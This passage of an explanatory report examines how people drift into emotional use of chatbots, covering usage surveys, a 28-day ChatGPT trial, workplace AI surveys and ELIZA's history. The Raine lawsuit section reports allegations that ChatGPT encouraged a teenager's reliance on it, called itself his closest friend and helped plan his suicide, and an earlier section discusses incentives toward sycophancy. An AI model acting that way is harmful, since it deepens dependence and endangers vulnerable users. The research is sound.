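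Surveys, in which people report their own use, produce larger figures. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which about 25 percent of users had turned to AI for emotional support. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 12 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion.

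These figures are compatible with a 3 percent share of conversations, as the table shows. The two are not directly comparable, because a survey of whether people have ever sought support counts someone who did so once, a year ago. Together, the company records and the surveys suggest that emotional use accounts for a small share of chatbot activity but is a fairly common experience among users.

### How drift begins

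Shi and colleagues compare how emotional use of chatbots begins to how coworkers become friends. One mentions something personal, the other responds warmly, and the relationship changes. Similarly, someone asking a chatbot to help with an apology may reveal guilt about a fight with a partner, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor may reveal how frightened they are.

This drift is more likely because a chatbot is available late at night or straight after an argument, when friends may be asleep or busy. Confiding in it also seems to carry less risk of embarrassment or of burdening a friend. These reasons explain how the drift could happen, but the apology and doctor examples are only illustrations, so other evidence is needed to show that it does.

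Some of that evidence comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI partners. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used language models to classify 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Only 16.7 percent of the posts described how a relationship had begun. The beginning was unplanned in 10.2 percent of all posts and deliberate in 6.5 percent. In 6.6 percent of all posts, or about 100, the relationship had grown out of practical tasks. Most of the other unplanned relationships began with entertainment or curiosity.

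One member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji, saying please and thank you, and using terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot. Another worked with a chatbot on poetry and creative projects for several months before the relationship became romantic. Each step was small, as in function creep, but here the users themselves changed what the tool was for.

About six in ten of the posts that described a beginning described an unplanned one. This proportion is uncertain. The researchers could collect only top-ranked posts, which may favour the stories members most enjoy. They also checked the labels with a second language model, and the two sets of labels agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several labels, an average of about half the labels assigned by either model were assigned by both.

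Members also had a reason to present their relationships as unplanned, because outsiders mocked them and an accidental romance sounds less desperate. In their introductions, many insisted that they were not lonely and had never looked for an AI companion. More basically, someone who used ChatGPT for years without becoming attached to it would have no reason to post on the forum. The study is good evidence that practical use can lead to an intimate relationship, but it cannot show how often this happens.

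The posts also suggest that people can drift into a relationship with a chatbot and then deliberately shape it. Members told their chatbots which replies felt right and which sounded too sterile. They saved descriptions of how a companion spoke and pasted them into the settings when its style changed. Domestication researchers would recognise this as the work users do to make a product their own.

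### One tool, several uses

Manoli and colleagues studied heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika to see whether people used assistants and companions for different purposes. They surveyed 202 people, half of them ChatGPT users and half Replika users, and interviewed 30. Survey participants had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Many participants moved easily between practical and emotional uses. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing assistant.

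Participants liked similar things about both products. They liked humanlike qualities, such as replies that seemed to respond to their feelings, and qualities that no person has, such as constant availability and endless patience. Many became deeply attached to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities.

The researchers call this mixed use "fluid", and it complicates the idea that users drift from work to intimacy. Someone who asks for help with a report, talks about a parent's illness and then returns to the report has not necessarily moved in that direction. The study recruited heavy users, many of them from groups devoted to each chatbot, so it provides little evidence about people who use ChatGPT for ten minutes a week.

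Most of this evidence depends on what people choose to tell researchers or other forum members. In *From Tutor to Confidant*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined people's actual conversations with ChatGPT. They collected the complete chat histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, covering December 2022 to January 2024 and containing 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and a language model then labelled the rest.

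The students seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for their courses, since activity fell during the spring, summer and winter breaks. But the researchers identified "emotional companion" as one of five ways students used it. Students moved between these uses, which also included getting academic work done, thinking about their own learning and repairing conversations that had gone wrong.

A later version of the research, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), draws on the same messages but renames the emotional category "Anthropomorphic Sensemaking". The change matters when counting emotional use, because a student who thanks ChatGPT or gets angry with it may be confiding in it, or may be using conversational language to work out how to handle an unfamiliar system.

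The student study was also limited to 36 people at one university who were willing to hand over their chat histories, and the researchers collected no information about age, gender or subject of study. Still, it shows emotional and academic uses side by side in real records.

Anthropic found that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that. It did not report how often this happened. It also did not follow users over time, so it could not tell whether the same people later returned for company.

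*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time. Among 331 people who answered two surveys and were still using chatbots at the second, the number describing some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. More than half described several types of use by the second survey. The rise could reflect a gradual drift into companionship, but the share of people describing each specific kind of relationship changed much less. Romantic or intimate partnerships, for example, went from 3.3 to 3.6 percent. These figures also leave out people who had stopped using chatbots, and people who found companionship disappointing may have been more likely to stop.

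### What the companies contribute

Users start most of these changes, but the products make them easier, for example by storing information between conversations so that a chatbot can refer to an earlier problem. Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to get people to spend more time with a chatbot and return to it more often. They think these incentives also encourage sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy agreement.

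Each extra minute on the Minitel brought in money, but the financial incentive for chatbot providers is less simple. Like an American telephone company with flat-rate local calls, a provider that charges a fixed monthly fee earns nothing more from a long conversation, and it has to pay for the computing. But an attached user has a strong reason to keep subscribing. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described applying for 13-hour shifts to afford access to a particular ChatGPT model.

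Providers have mostly tolerated emotional use while setting some limits. Manoli and colleagues note that OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a practical tool and cautions against emotional reliance. Anthropic says Claude is not designed for emotional support, but the company does not prohibit using it that way. Claude resisted users' requests or challenged their statements in fewer than 10 percent of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic has also begun working with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support.

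Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive during these conversations. It did not find the downward spiral that some critics had feared, but the improvement may have little to do with comfort. People usually start by describing a problem and then discuss what to do about it, which tends to take more neutral language. Anthropic also measured only the language used during the conversation, not how people felt afterward.

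### Does one emotional conversation lead to another?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the choice of a confidant is path-dependent. When people stumble into emotional use of AI and it goes well, they learn that AI can be supportive, so next time they are more likely to choose AI and less likely to choose a person. Other people are sometimes busy, tired or distracted, so returning to them seems harder by comparison. Over time, this could weaken the relationships that people build by confiding in each other.

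The argument rests on three claims that need different evidence: that a conversation with AI changes people's preferences, that the changed preferences affect whom they talk to, and that this change in behaviour damages their relationships.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on emotional support from chatbots, one using ChatGPT and the other Claude. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so only some people got their choice. The partners talked by text for five minutes.

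Talking to a chatbot improved people's opinion of it, whether they had first chosen a human or AI. After their conversations, those who had chosen a human rated the chatbot's support about as highly as those who had chosen AI had rated it beforehand. Of the people who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1 percent said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger.

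Judging by the paper's counts, most of this gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to talk to a human again, so it is weaker evidence that AI draws people in than it appears. Among this group, the share preferring AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent, and they had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected. Among those who talked to a chatbot, about 68 percent had already preferred AI at the start, and that share rose by only two or three percentage points.

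The experiments support path dependence, both towards AI and towards people. Five minutes with a person changed more minds than five minutes with a chatbot, perhaps because people who already favoured AI had less room to move towards it. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have answered strategically, asking for the opposite of what they wanted because the study had ignored their first choice. Another limitation is that the human partners were strangers in an online experiment, who are poor substitutes for a friend or a therapist.

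### The 28-day trial

The main evidence for a lasting change comes from a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The final sample was 981 adults who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of conversation with three ways of communicating. Some people discussed a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others discussed a non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Within each group, some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some spoke to an expressive one.

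The original report focused on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Shi and colleagues later analysed a different part of the survey. At the beginning and end, people answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, so they could choose both.

Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The change depended heavily on what people had talked about.

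| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Members of the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for a month, but their preferences hardly changed. Getting used to the product therefore does not explain the change in the other two groups, and the content of the conversations seems to matter.

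The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use, since nobody told its members to discuss personal matters. On average, only 9.6 percent of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much. This fits the idea that occasional emotional exchanges are enough to change what people want. Their preference for humans also fell, but not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

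Despite random assignment, the groups also differed before the first conversation, when 31.6 percent of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. The differences in preference for AI remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers.

Shi and colleagues overstate the result in two ways when they use it to argue for new regulation. They describe an 11.6 percent increase and a 10.3 percent decrease, but these are percentage points. They also say the chatbot had no instructions to behave as an emotional supporter. That was true of the text version, but the expressive voice, which about a third of participants used, had instructions to reflect users' emotions and to "foster a deep sense of empathy and connection". This does not undo the finding, because the preference analysis adjusted for the way people talked to the chatbot,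 but it makes the trial a less pure test of ordinary chatbot use.

A further analysis found that participants were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, and also if they had often shared problems. The researchers did not assign either at random, so these behaviours may not have caused the preference. Someone who finds it easy to confide in a machine will share more problems and receive more sympathetic replies, and that ease may also be why they end up preferring AI.

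### Loneliness and dependence

The trial did not find that people who had personal conversations became more dependent on ChatGPT, as would be expected if path dependence were already leading to emotional reliance. In one analysis, Fang and colleagues found that the personal group ended up slightly lonelier than the open-ended group (by 0.03 of a point on a four-point scale) but slightly less emotionally dependent (by 0.06 of a point on a five-point scale). In a second analysis, which accounted for each person answering the questions several times, neither difference was statistically significant.

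People can prefer AI without being emotionally dependent on it. For example, someone can find ChatGPT useful for talking through a family argument without feeling that they could not bear to lose access to it. Participants rated their agreement with statements about feelings like this one, and their average dependence score after the first week was low, at 1.45 out of 5.

The amount of use was more consistently linked to worse outcomes. After adjustment for their earlier scores, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence at the end of the trial. These differences were also small. A person whose daily use was one standard deviation above average, which is heavy but not extreme, scored 0.03 to 0.1 points higher on dependence, depending on the analysis. Participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes, so the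 trial cannot show whether longer conversations made people lonelier or lonelier people chose to talk for longer.

Dependence was also linked to non-personal topics. Among heavy users, people who discussed them became more dependent than those in the open-ended group. The researchers suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions, which a provider looking only for emotional language would miss.

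Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely during the month but also saw slightly less of other people. Neither change is good evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. A holiday or a change of season could have caused either change.

### What people say they would do

The preference results are based entirely on participants' own reports of whom they would choose, and nobody checked whom they turned to the next time they had a problem. Someone who said they would discuss a personal issue with AI might still phone their sister, and other people may underestimate how often they will open a chatbot. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on actual behaviour is unknown.

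Participants also knew they were in a study. They received daily reminders to talk to ChatGPT and $100 for completing the study. After a month of being asked to discuss their lives with a chatbot, some may have concluded that it was normal to say they would do this.

The study enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981, after removing those who missed too many tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT were probably more likely to skip sessions. If so, the results describe people who could tolerate a daily conversation with it, and the effect in the general population could be smaller.

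The trial is therefore fairly good evidence for the first part of the path-dependence argument, that personal conversations with AI can change people's stated preferences over a month. The other two parts remain open, because the trial did not record whether people confided less in friends and family as a result, and 28 days is a short time for a friendship to end. At the end of the trial, 72.3 percent of the personal group would still have chosen a human.

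Other research gives some reason for concern about longer use. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes a study of companion chatbots in which people turned to AI because they were lonely, but continued use could deepen their disconnection from others. Neither finding proves that general-purpose chatbots cause isolation, and people already withdrawn from friends may be the most likely to keep an AI companion.

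### The Raine lawsuit

The best-known alleged case of drift concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in California that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in 2024, then confided in it about his distress and eventually about suicide. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his reliance on it and helped him plan his death.

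The family also testified before the US Senate. Shi and colleagues quote their testimony that the chatbot gradually presented itself as Adam's closest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. One quoted message ends, "Still listening. Still your friend."

These are the family's allegations, not a court's findings. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

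The allegation that Adam drifted from using ChatGPT for homework to confiding in it is separate from the question of who was responsible. To establish drift, someone would need to read the conversations in order, find when Adam first brought up his feelings and see how the chatbot replied. Selected messages, however disturbing, cannot show whether requests for homework help led him to confide in ChatGPT or whether he would have sought it out anyway. Responsibility depends more on what the chatbot did once he was in danger. If it encouraged a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his family, that would be a grave failure even if he had first opened ChatGPT to talk about suicide.

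## Emotional use of AI at work

Most studies of how people confide in general-purpose chatbots cover use through personal accounts. Many employers now supply similar assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office programs like Word and Outlook. Employees can bring the same troubles to these tools as they bring to ChatGPT at home. It is unclear how many do, because almost all the evidence is self-reported in surveys, and the results vary widely.

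### A survey of 1,545 AI users

The most useful of these surveys is by Constance Noonan Hadley, an organisational psychologist at Boston University, and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They questioned 1,545 American knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who regularly used AI. Harvard Business Review published the results in its May–June 2026 issue as *Employees Are Relying on AI for Personal Support. That's Risky*.

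Hadley and Wright adapted the Relationship Functions Inventory, a questionnaire that normally measures how much support people get from their human colleagues. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI is my best friend in my work*, 74 percent of the workers used AI for at least one of four kinds of personal or social support:

- 64 percent for career development advice
- 54 percent for personal growth and building skills
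- 50 percent for friendship and enjoyment
- 35 percent for emotional support and coping with stress.

The 74 percent figure is a poor measure of emotional use because it includes career advice and skill-building. The breakdown puts the share who used AI for friendship or emotional support between 50 and 74 percent. But "friendship and enjoyment" is also broad, and might include someone who only liked the chatbot's jokes. The 35 percent figure is the closest measure of emotional use.

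None of these figures measures how many workers had given AI an intimate role. The 35 percent, for example, could include someone who complained to a chatbot after one bad meeting. But some workers probably had given AI such a role. One participant called it "my best friend in my work", and a manager said it "makes me feel heard and important". In Quartz's *The new office spouse is AI*, Lucy Clarke, who founded a search company in Berlin, describes AI as her "office spouse", which she turned to after parting ways with her co-founder.

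### Loneliness among the same workers

Hadley and Wright also measured loneliness at work. The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, reports that 16 percent of participants scored high for loneliness and 36 percent scored medium. Only 12 percent said that AI made them feel less lonely.

Before the article came out, Hadley discussed early results in *AI, Loneliness and the Future of Connection at Work*, an episode of the Digital HR Leaders podcast. Participants who used AI for social support tended to be slightly less lonely than those who did not, although some said that AI made them lonelier. Hadley later told Canadian HR Reporter that the data did not suggest that talking to AI generally makes people lonelier, but that it "doesn't solve for loneliness" either.

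The small difference might exist because AI comforts people, or because sociable people are more inclined to chat, including with software. Hadley and Wright measured everyone only once, so they cannot tell which came first. To find out, they would have needed to follow the same workers over time or randomly assign some of them to use AI for support.

The sample also excluded people who do not regularly use AI, so the 35 percent applies only to knowledge workers who do. If, hypothetically, half of knowledge workers used AI regularly and the other half never used it, the share among all of them would be about 17 percent. The results may also combine use of employers' tools with use of personal accounts. Someone who confides in ChatGPT on their own phone at lunch and someone who confides in the company's Copilot could give the same answer, although only the second would leave a record on the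 employer's system.

Only 33 percent of participants had received any guidance from leaders on how AI might affect their relationships at work. On the podcast, Hadley said that nobody in the study had mentioned leaders talking to them about this. She may have been referring to the stories that participants recorded in their own words. If so, a third of participants reported receiving guidance when asked directly, but nobody brought it up when invited to talk openly about AI.

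### How a survey gets to 99 percent

The *Friends at Work 2.0 Survey* (2025), by the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, reports that 99 percent of 1,019 American professionals were interested in having a chatbot as a "close friend or trusted companion" at work, with 58 percent very interested and 41 percent somewhat interested.

The question was about a hypothetical product, so respondents could say they were somewhat interested without committing to use it. A "trusted companion at work" could also mean just a reliable assistant. A Fortune newsletter nevertheless ran the result under the headline *Most workers want an AI chatbot to be their work best friends*. In it, Stoller (2025) quotes Leslie Hammer, a specialist in workplace health, who was "very skeptical" that AI could reduce loneliness.

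Other answers in the same survey are also suspiciously close to unanimous. Ninety-eight percent of respondents had at least one close friend at work, up from 79 percent a year earlier, and the average number of such friends rose from 2.3 to 4.5. The share who felt isolated at least sometimes also nearly doubled, to 45 percent. People can have more friends and still feel more alone, but changes this large in one year suggest that KPMG reached a different kind of respondent, or that many people agreed with whatever they were asked.

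KPMG used a different pollster in April 2026 and weighted the answers to match the American population. In KPMG's *Friends at Work 3.0* (2026), 26 percent of desk workers had close personal friends at work and another 43 percent had friends they socialised with during working hours. The definitions differ from the 2025 ones, but these figures are much more plausible. The 2026 report has no new figure for interest in an AI friend.

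Three other surveys asked about related behaviour or attitudes. Workday (2026), which sells human resources and finance software, surveyed staff at large organisations. Burlacu and Monahan (2025), in *From Tools to Teammates*, reported a survey for Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The business website Founder Reports published its own survey in *Workers Are Skipping Their Company's Mental Health Benefits and Talking to AI*.

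| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadley and Wright | US knowledge workers who regularly used AI | Used AI for emotional support and coping with stress | 35% |
| Workday | Staff of large organisations in seven countries who actively used AI | Used AI for companionship in the past 12 months | 37% |
| Founder Reports | US workers | Had talked to a chatbot about work stress | 42.6% |
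| Burlacu and Monahan | Employees who reported the largest productivity gains from AI | Had a better relationship with AI than with coworkers | 64% |
| KPMG | US office professionals | Were interested in a possible AI friend or companion | 99% |

The three lowest figures describe things people said they had done, while the two highest describe attitudes, which probably explains much of the gap. The lowest three are also less consistent than they look, because companionship, coping and talking about stress are different activities. Founder Reports has the highest figure of the three even though it did not survey only people who use AI. It does not explain how it recruited its 2,000 respondents, so its figure may reflect who responded more than what American workers do.

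Upwork's 64 percent figure describes only the quarter of full-time employees who reported the largest productivity gains. The survey covered 2,500 people, but half were executives and a quarter were freelancers. That leaves 625 full-time employees, so the top quarter would be about 156 people. It would be wrong to quote the figure as the share of all workers who get on better with AI than with people.

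Sponsors' interests probably affected which questions the surveys asked and which results they promoted. Burlacu and Monahan present freelancers as a model for healthy use of AI, a convenient conclusion for a company that connects businesses with freelancers. MOO, a stationery company, commissioned a survey of 1,000 American knowledge workers in May 2025. Its report, *The AI loneliness epidemic (and how we're tackling it)*, reports that 51 percent preferred sticky notes, while 43 percent used AI assistants. A sponsor has little reason to publicise results that would hurt its business, though this does not make the answers false.

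Estimates of loneliness vary just as much. HR Brew cites a 2024 Gallup poll in which one in five workers worldwide reported feeling lonely, compared with 45 percent in KPMG's 2025 survey, 52 percent in Hadley and Wright's and, according to HR Dive, nearly 79 percent in MOO's. HR Dive also notes that 84 percent of employees whose employers urged them to use AI reported loneliness, and says the two may be linked. But that is only about five percentage points above the overall figure, and younger workers were lonelier in the same survey. Age could explain the difference if employers were also more likely to urge younger workers to use AI.

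### Missing records from workplace tools

Companies that run chatbots could check these answers against actual conversations, but the large published studies of emotional use leave out workplace accounts. OpenAI's study covered personal ChatGPT accounts, and Anthropic's covered free and Pro Claude accounts. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered Copilot but excluded enterprise and school accounts, according to GeekWire. Search Engine Journal notes that the study does not describe how people use Copilot inside Microsoft 365 at work.

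Consumer figures of 2 or 3 percent may not hold for an employer's assistant. Emotional use might be rarer at work because employees worry that a manager could read what they type, or more common because the assistant is already open just after a bad meeting. The risk of exposure does not always stop people. Sergeant Quon and Bogdan Bărbulescu both sent intimate messages through work accounts despite their employers' rules.

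Microsoft has since published some enterprise data. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied how people use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* covers more than 100,000 workplace Copilot chats from one week in February 2026:

| Purpose | Share of classified user goals |
|---|---|
| Analysing, reasoning and deciding | 49% |
| Interacting with others | 19% |
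| Producing work | 17% |
| Gathering information | 15% |

These four categories add up to 100 percent, and none covers personal matters. Microsoft took them from O*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs. As in the consumer studies, the software can miss feelings that someone mentions during another task. If a worker described a quarrel while asking for help with an email, the software would probably count the request as communicating with supervisors or peers, which made up 8 percent of the total.

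This classification suits Microsoft's purpose of finding out what work people do with Copilot, but it cannot show whether emotional use of workplace AI is rare or common. That would require searching a sample of workplace conversations for emotional use, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with personal accounts. Hadley is working with Microsoft researchers on a study of AI dependency and problematic use, which may provide some of the missing evidence.

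In its 2026 survey, KPMG asked workers where they were most likely to go with a question at work, and counted public AI separately from the company's own AI. Among desk workers, 13 percent chose public AI and 10 percent chose their company's. The survey covered general questions, and people might choose differently for personal ones. Still, if staff divide even ordinary questions between the two, a survey about "AI" in general could greatly overstate how much they confide in their employer's tool.

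### AI and relations among colleagues

Hadley and Wright fear that AI will weaken relationships at work even if it comforts individuals. Employees may have fewer tasks that require other people and less practice in dealing with them. They may also lose the trust that comes from asking each other for help. What one participant called a "false friendship" could also deepen their loneliness. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that she often no longer contacts colleagues, experts or research assistants she would once have asked for help.

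Surveys conflict on whether this is happening generally. In MOO's survey, 65 percent of workers said they turned to AI tools first. In KPMG's 2025 survey, 86 percent said that AI agents had increased the need for human collaboration, though its respondents agreed with nearly every statement.

*No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence, but about older technology. The paper, published in the Journal of Applied Psychology, reports four studies with 794 participants. The data for the first two were collected in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers reasoned that people automatically monitor whether others accept them, and that an AI system that works like a colleague may trigger this monitoring without giving the smiles and other signals people look for. Employees could then feel lonely, but they could also want company more and go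 out of their way to help coworkers.

The first study followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company. The engineers reported how often they worked with AI and, a week later, how lonely they felt and how much they wanted company. After another week, a coworker rated how much each engineer helped others, and a family member reported on the engineer's insomnia and drinking. These outside reports strengthen the study because people may not judge their own helpfulness accurately.

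Engineers who used AI more were somewhat lonelier. The correlation was 0.24, so AI use accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in loneliness. Lonelier engineers slept worse and drank more. Engineers who used AI more also had a stronger wish for company, and those with a stronger wish for company helped coworkers more. But the overall correlation between AI use and helping was only 0.10, which was not statistically significant, so the finding that AI use leads to helping depends on the link through the wish for company.

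The second study was an experiment with 120 property consultants in Indonesia. For three working days, Tang and colleagues had some of them use AI as much as possible and others not use it at all. Afterwards the AI group scored about 2.1 points higher on loneliness. That is about one and a half times the standard deviation among the Taiwanese engineers, which was 1.4 points on the same questions. The AI group also reported a much stronger wish for company. Loneliness was again associated with insomnia, but not significantly with drinking.

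This experiment is better evidence of cause than the first study because it assigned people at random, but the effect is surprisingly large for three days. The consultants knew which instructions they had received, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The comparison group also had to give up tools they normally used at work and may have talked to colleagues more to make up for it, in which case the experiment partly measured the effect of banning AI.

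The effect of AI use also depended on attachment anxiety, a tendency to want close relationships and worry about losing them. In Indonesia, AI use increased loneliness by about 3.0 points among people with high anxiety and 1.2 points among those with low anxiety. The Taiwanese study found no such difference for loneliness.

The consultants used AI to match customers with properties and estimate prices, so the software could have offered them little emotional support. A chatbot can respond warmly to what a person says, and might therefore leave them less lonely than these systems did. But the wish for company also seemed to lead employees to help each other, so a chatbot that satisfied it might make people feel better and also give them less reason to approach a colleague. Tang and colleagues could not test this with the systems of the time.

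### Rehearsing a hard conversation

AI can also help people prepare for difficult conversations at work. Rada, in *When Digital Companions Join the Workday*, describes a manager who used it before discussing an employee's performance. She tried out different wording and felt calmer, comparing the process to "thinking out loud without judgment". Rada does not say how many people took part in the research or whether such conversations went better, so the example shows only that rehearsal can reduce anxiety beforehand.

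Practising with AI may also stop people from learning to do without it. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic named Rinne, who calls handing over tasks that need empathy or courage "socially offloading". Rinne argues that employees who always ask AI how to answer their boss do not learn how to build a relationship with their boss. Much depends on whether people still have the conversation themselves. The manager in Rada's example had to sit down with the employee and respond to whatever the employee said, while someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply gets much less practice. An article in Harvard Business Review (March 2026) similarly supports using AI as a coach for difficult conversations but not as a way to build relationships.

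Rada also describes a financial analyst who began each day by asking AI to summarise her priorities and felt disoriented when her company temporarily restricted access. Her reaction shows that the routine mattered to her, but it does not establish emotional reliance. Many people would be unsettled by losing their calendar for a week, and nothing in the account suggests that AI had displaced other people or harmed her life.

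### Staff who would tell no one else

The case for emotional use is strongest for employees with nobody to confide in, because a chatbot would not be taking a friend's place. In KPMG's 2026 survey, 37 percent of people who did not socialise at work felt they could not talk to anyone about their mental health, compared with 5 percent of those with close personal friends at work. The 37 percent figure is unreliable, because only 558 people answered the question and probably about a tenth of them did not socialise at work, but the difference between the two groups is large.

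Many workers are also unwilling to confide in their employer. Founder Reports asked people whom they could be completely honest with if work was harming their well-being. Of those asked, 20.9 percent chose an AI chatbot, 17.2 percent their manager and 4.5 percent a human resources representative. Among people whose work affected their well-being every day, 28.9 percent chose AI and 12.3 percent their manager. Among those whose work never did, 9.2 percent chose AI and 26.6 percent their manager.

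Stress may make employees more cautious with their managers, but a bad manager could also cause both the stress and the reluctance to talk. In either case, a chatbot may be the only outlet at work that an employee trusts. The behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky told Founder Reports that AI can help a worker describe a problem but cannot change their workload. An employee who confides in a chatbot instead of a sympathetic manager may therefore feel better for a while but remain overworked, though one who would otherwise have told nobody loses little.

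## What the cases share and what they predict for workplace AI

People used the telephone, the Minitel, email, the smartphone, the search box and the general-purpose chatbot for private purposes, mostly before the tools' owners had planned for it. The table below lists the answers to the five questions for each tool.

| Tool | What was it for? | Who changed its use? | Which feature allowed it? | How did the owner respond? | Where did use settle? |
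|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Business and errands | Users, then advertisers | Flat-rate local calls | Discouraged chat, later sold it | Ordinary social calls |
| Minitel | Directory and information | Users, entrepreneurs and the PTT | Anonymity, one total on the bill | Took a share of the money | Chat alongside practical services |
| Email at work | Sharing computers, then business | Users | Free to staff, written alone | Banned it, then allowed a little and kept the power to read it | Everyday messages, with care over intimate ones |
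| Smartphone | Work email, then almost anything | Users, employers and phone makers | Always at hand, hard for others to read | Makers designed for it, employers divided the phone | Work and private life on one device |
| Search box | Finding web pages | Users, then Microsoft | Nobody seemed to be listening | Kept records, added crisis notices and turn limits | Private questions are common |
| Chatbot | Many tasks | Users, helped by the product | A sympathetic reply at any hour | Mostly tolerates it, with some limits | Still changing |

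### What recurs and what differs

Users usually found the social uses of a technology before its providers did. Young people were joking on the telephone two decades before AT&T's leaders saw any value in social calls. The features that helped users, such as a flat rate or a small screen, rarely had anything to do with feelings and also had ordinary practical uses.

Telling people what a tool was for had little effect on its own. People chatted despite instructions to keep to business in telephone directories, in the ARPANET's rules and from Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer. They also acted on the privacy they believed they had, whether or not they had it. Minitel services never received their users' names, but AOL kept its customers' searches and then published them.

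A low price encouraged private use but wasn't essential, since Minitel users paid by the minute and still chatted. Price influenced the owners more than the users. Telephone companies disliked local chatter that earned them nothing, while the PTT profited from every minute of Minitel chat. An employer earns nothing directly when its AI assistant consoles someone, so it has little reason to promote emotional use. It might still tolerate some, as many employers did with private email.

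The main difference between the cases is who answers. A telephone or an email program carries words to another person, who may disagree, get bored or have troubles of their own. A search engine originally returned pages that other people had written. A chatbot writes the answer itself, so a user can confide in it without involving anyone else.

### ELIZA and the secretary

In the 1960s, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that answered people. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who keeps patients talking by turning their statements back to them.

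*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how ELIZA worked. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence by a rule attached to that word and reassembled the pieces as a reply. When one user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program changed "my" to "your" and repeated the statement back to her. If it found no keyword, it produced an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

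Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting for ELIZA because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users therefore supplied most of the understanding ELIZA seemed to have.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

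This is one anecdote from Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, and it does not include what the secretary typed. She may have wanted to confide in the program or just disliked being watched while she typed. Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, note that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's published transcript. They also found signs that someone had tidied up that transcript, and their team has discussed whether the women were composites. But they consider it clear that the secretary used the program, and in August 2024 they reported that they were fairly certain of her name.

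ELIZA is weak evidence of drift. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, so they began with a personal conversation, and some of the emotion was probably acting. The secretary's story still suggests that someone can want privacy with a program while knowing exactly what it is. In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with such a program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" seems too strong for the secretary, since nothing in the story suggests she was mistaken about the machine.

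Her request also shows that she was willing to type to the machine but did not want a person, in this case her boss, to see what she typed. An employee using a company's AI assistant may be in a similar position if a manager can read the transcript.

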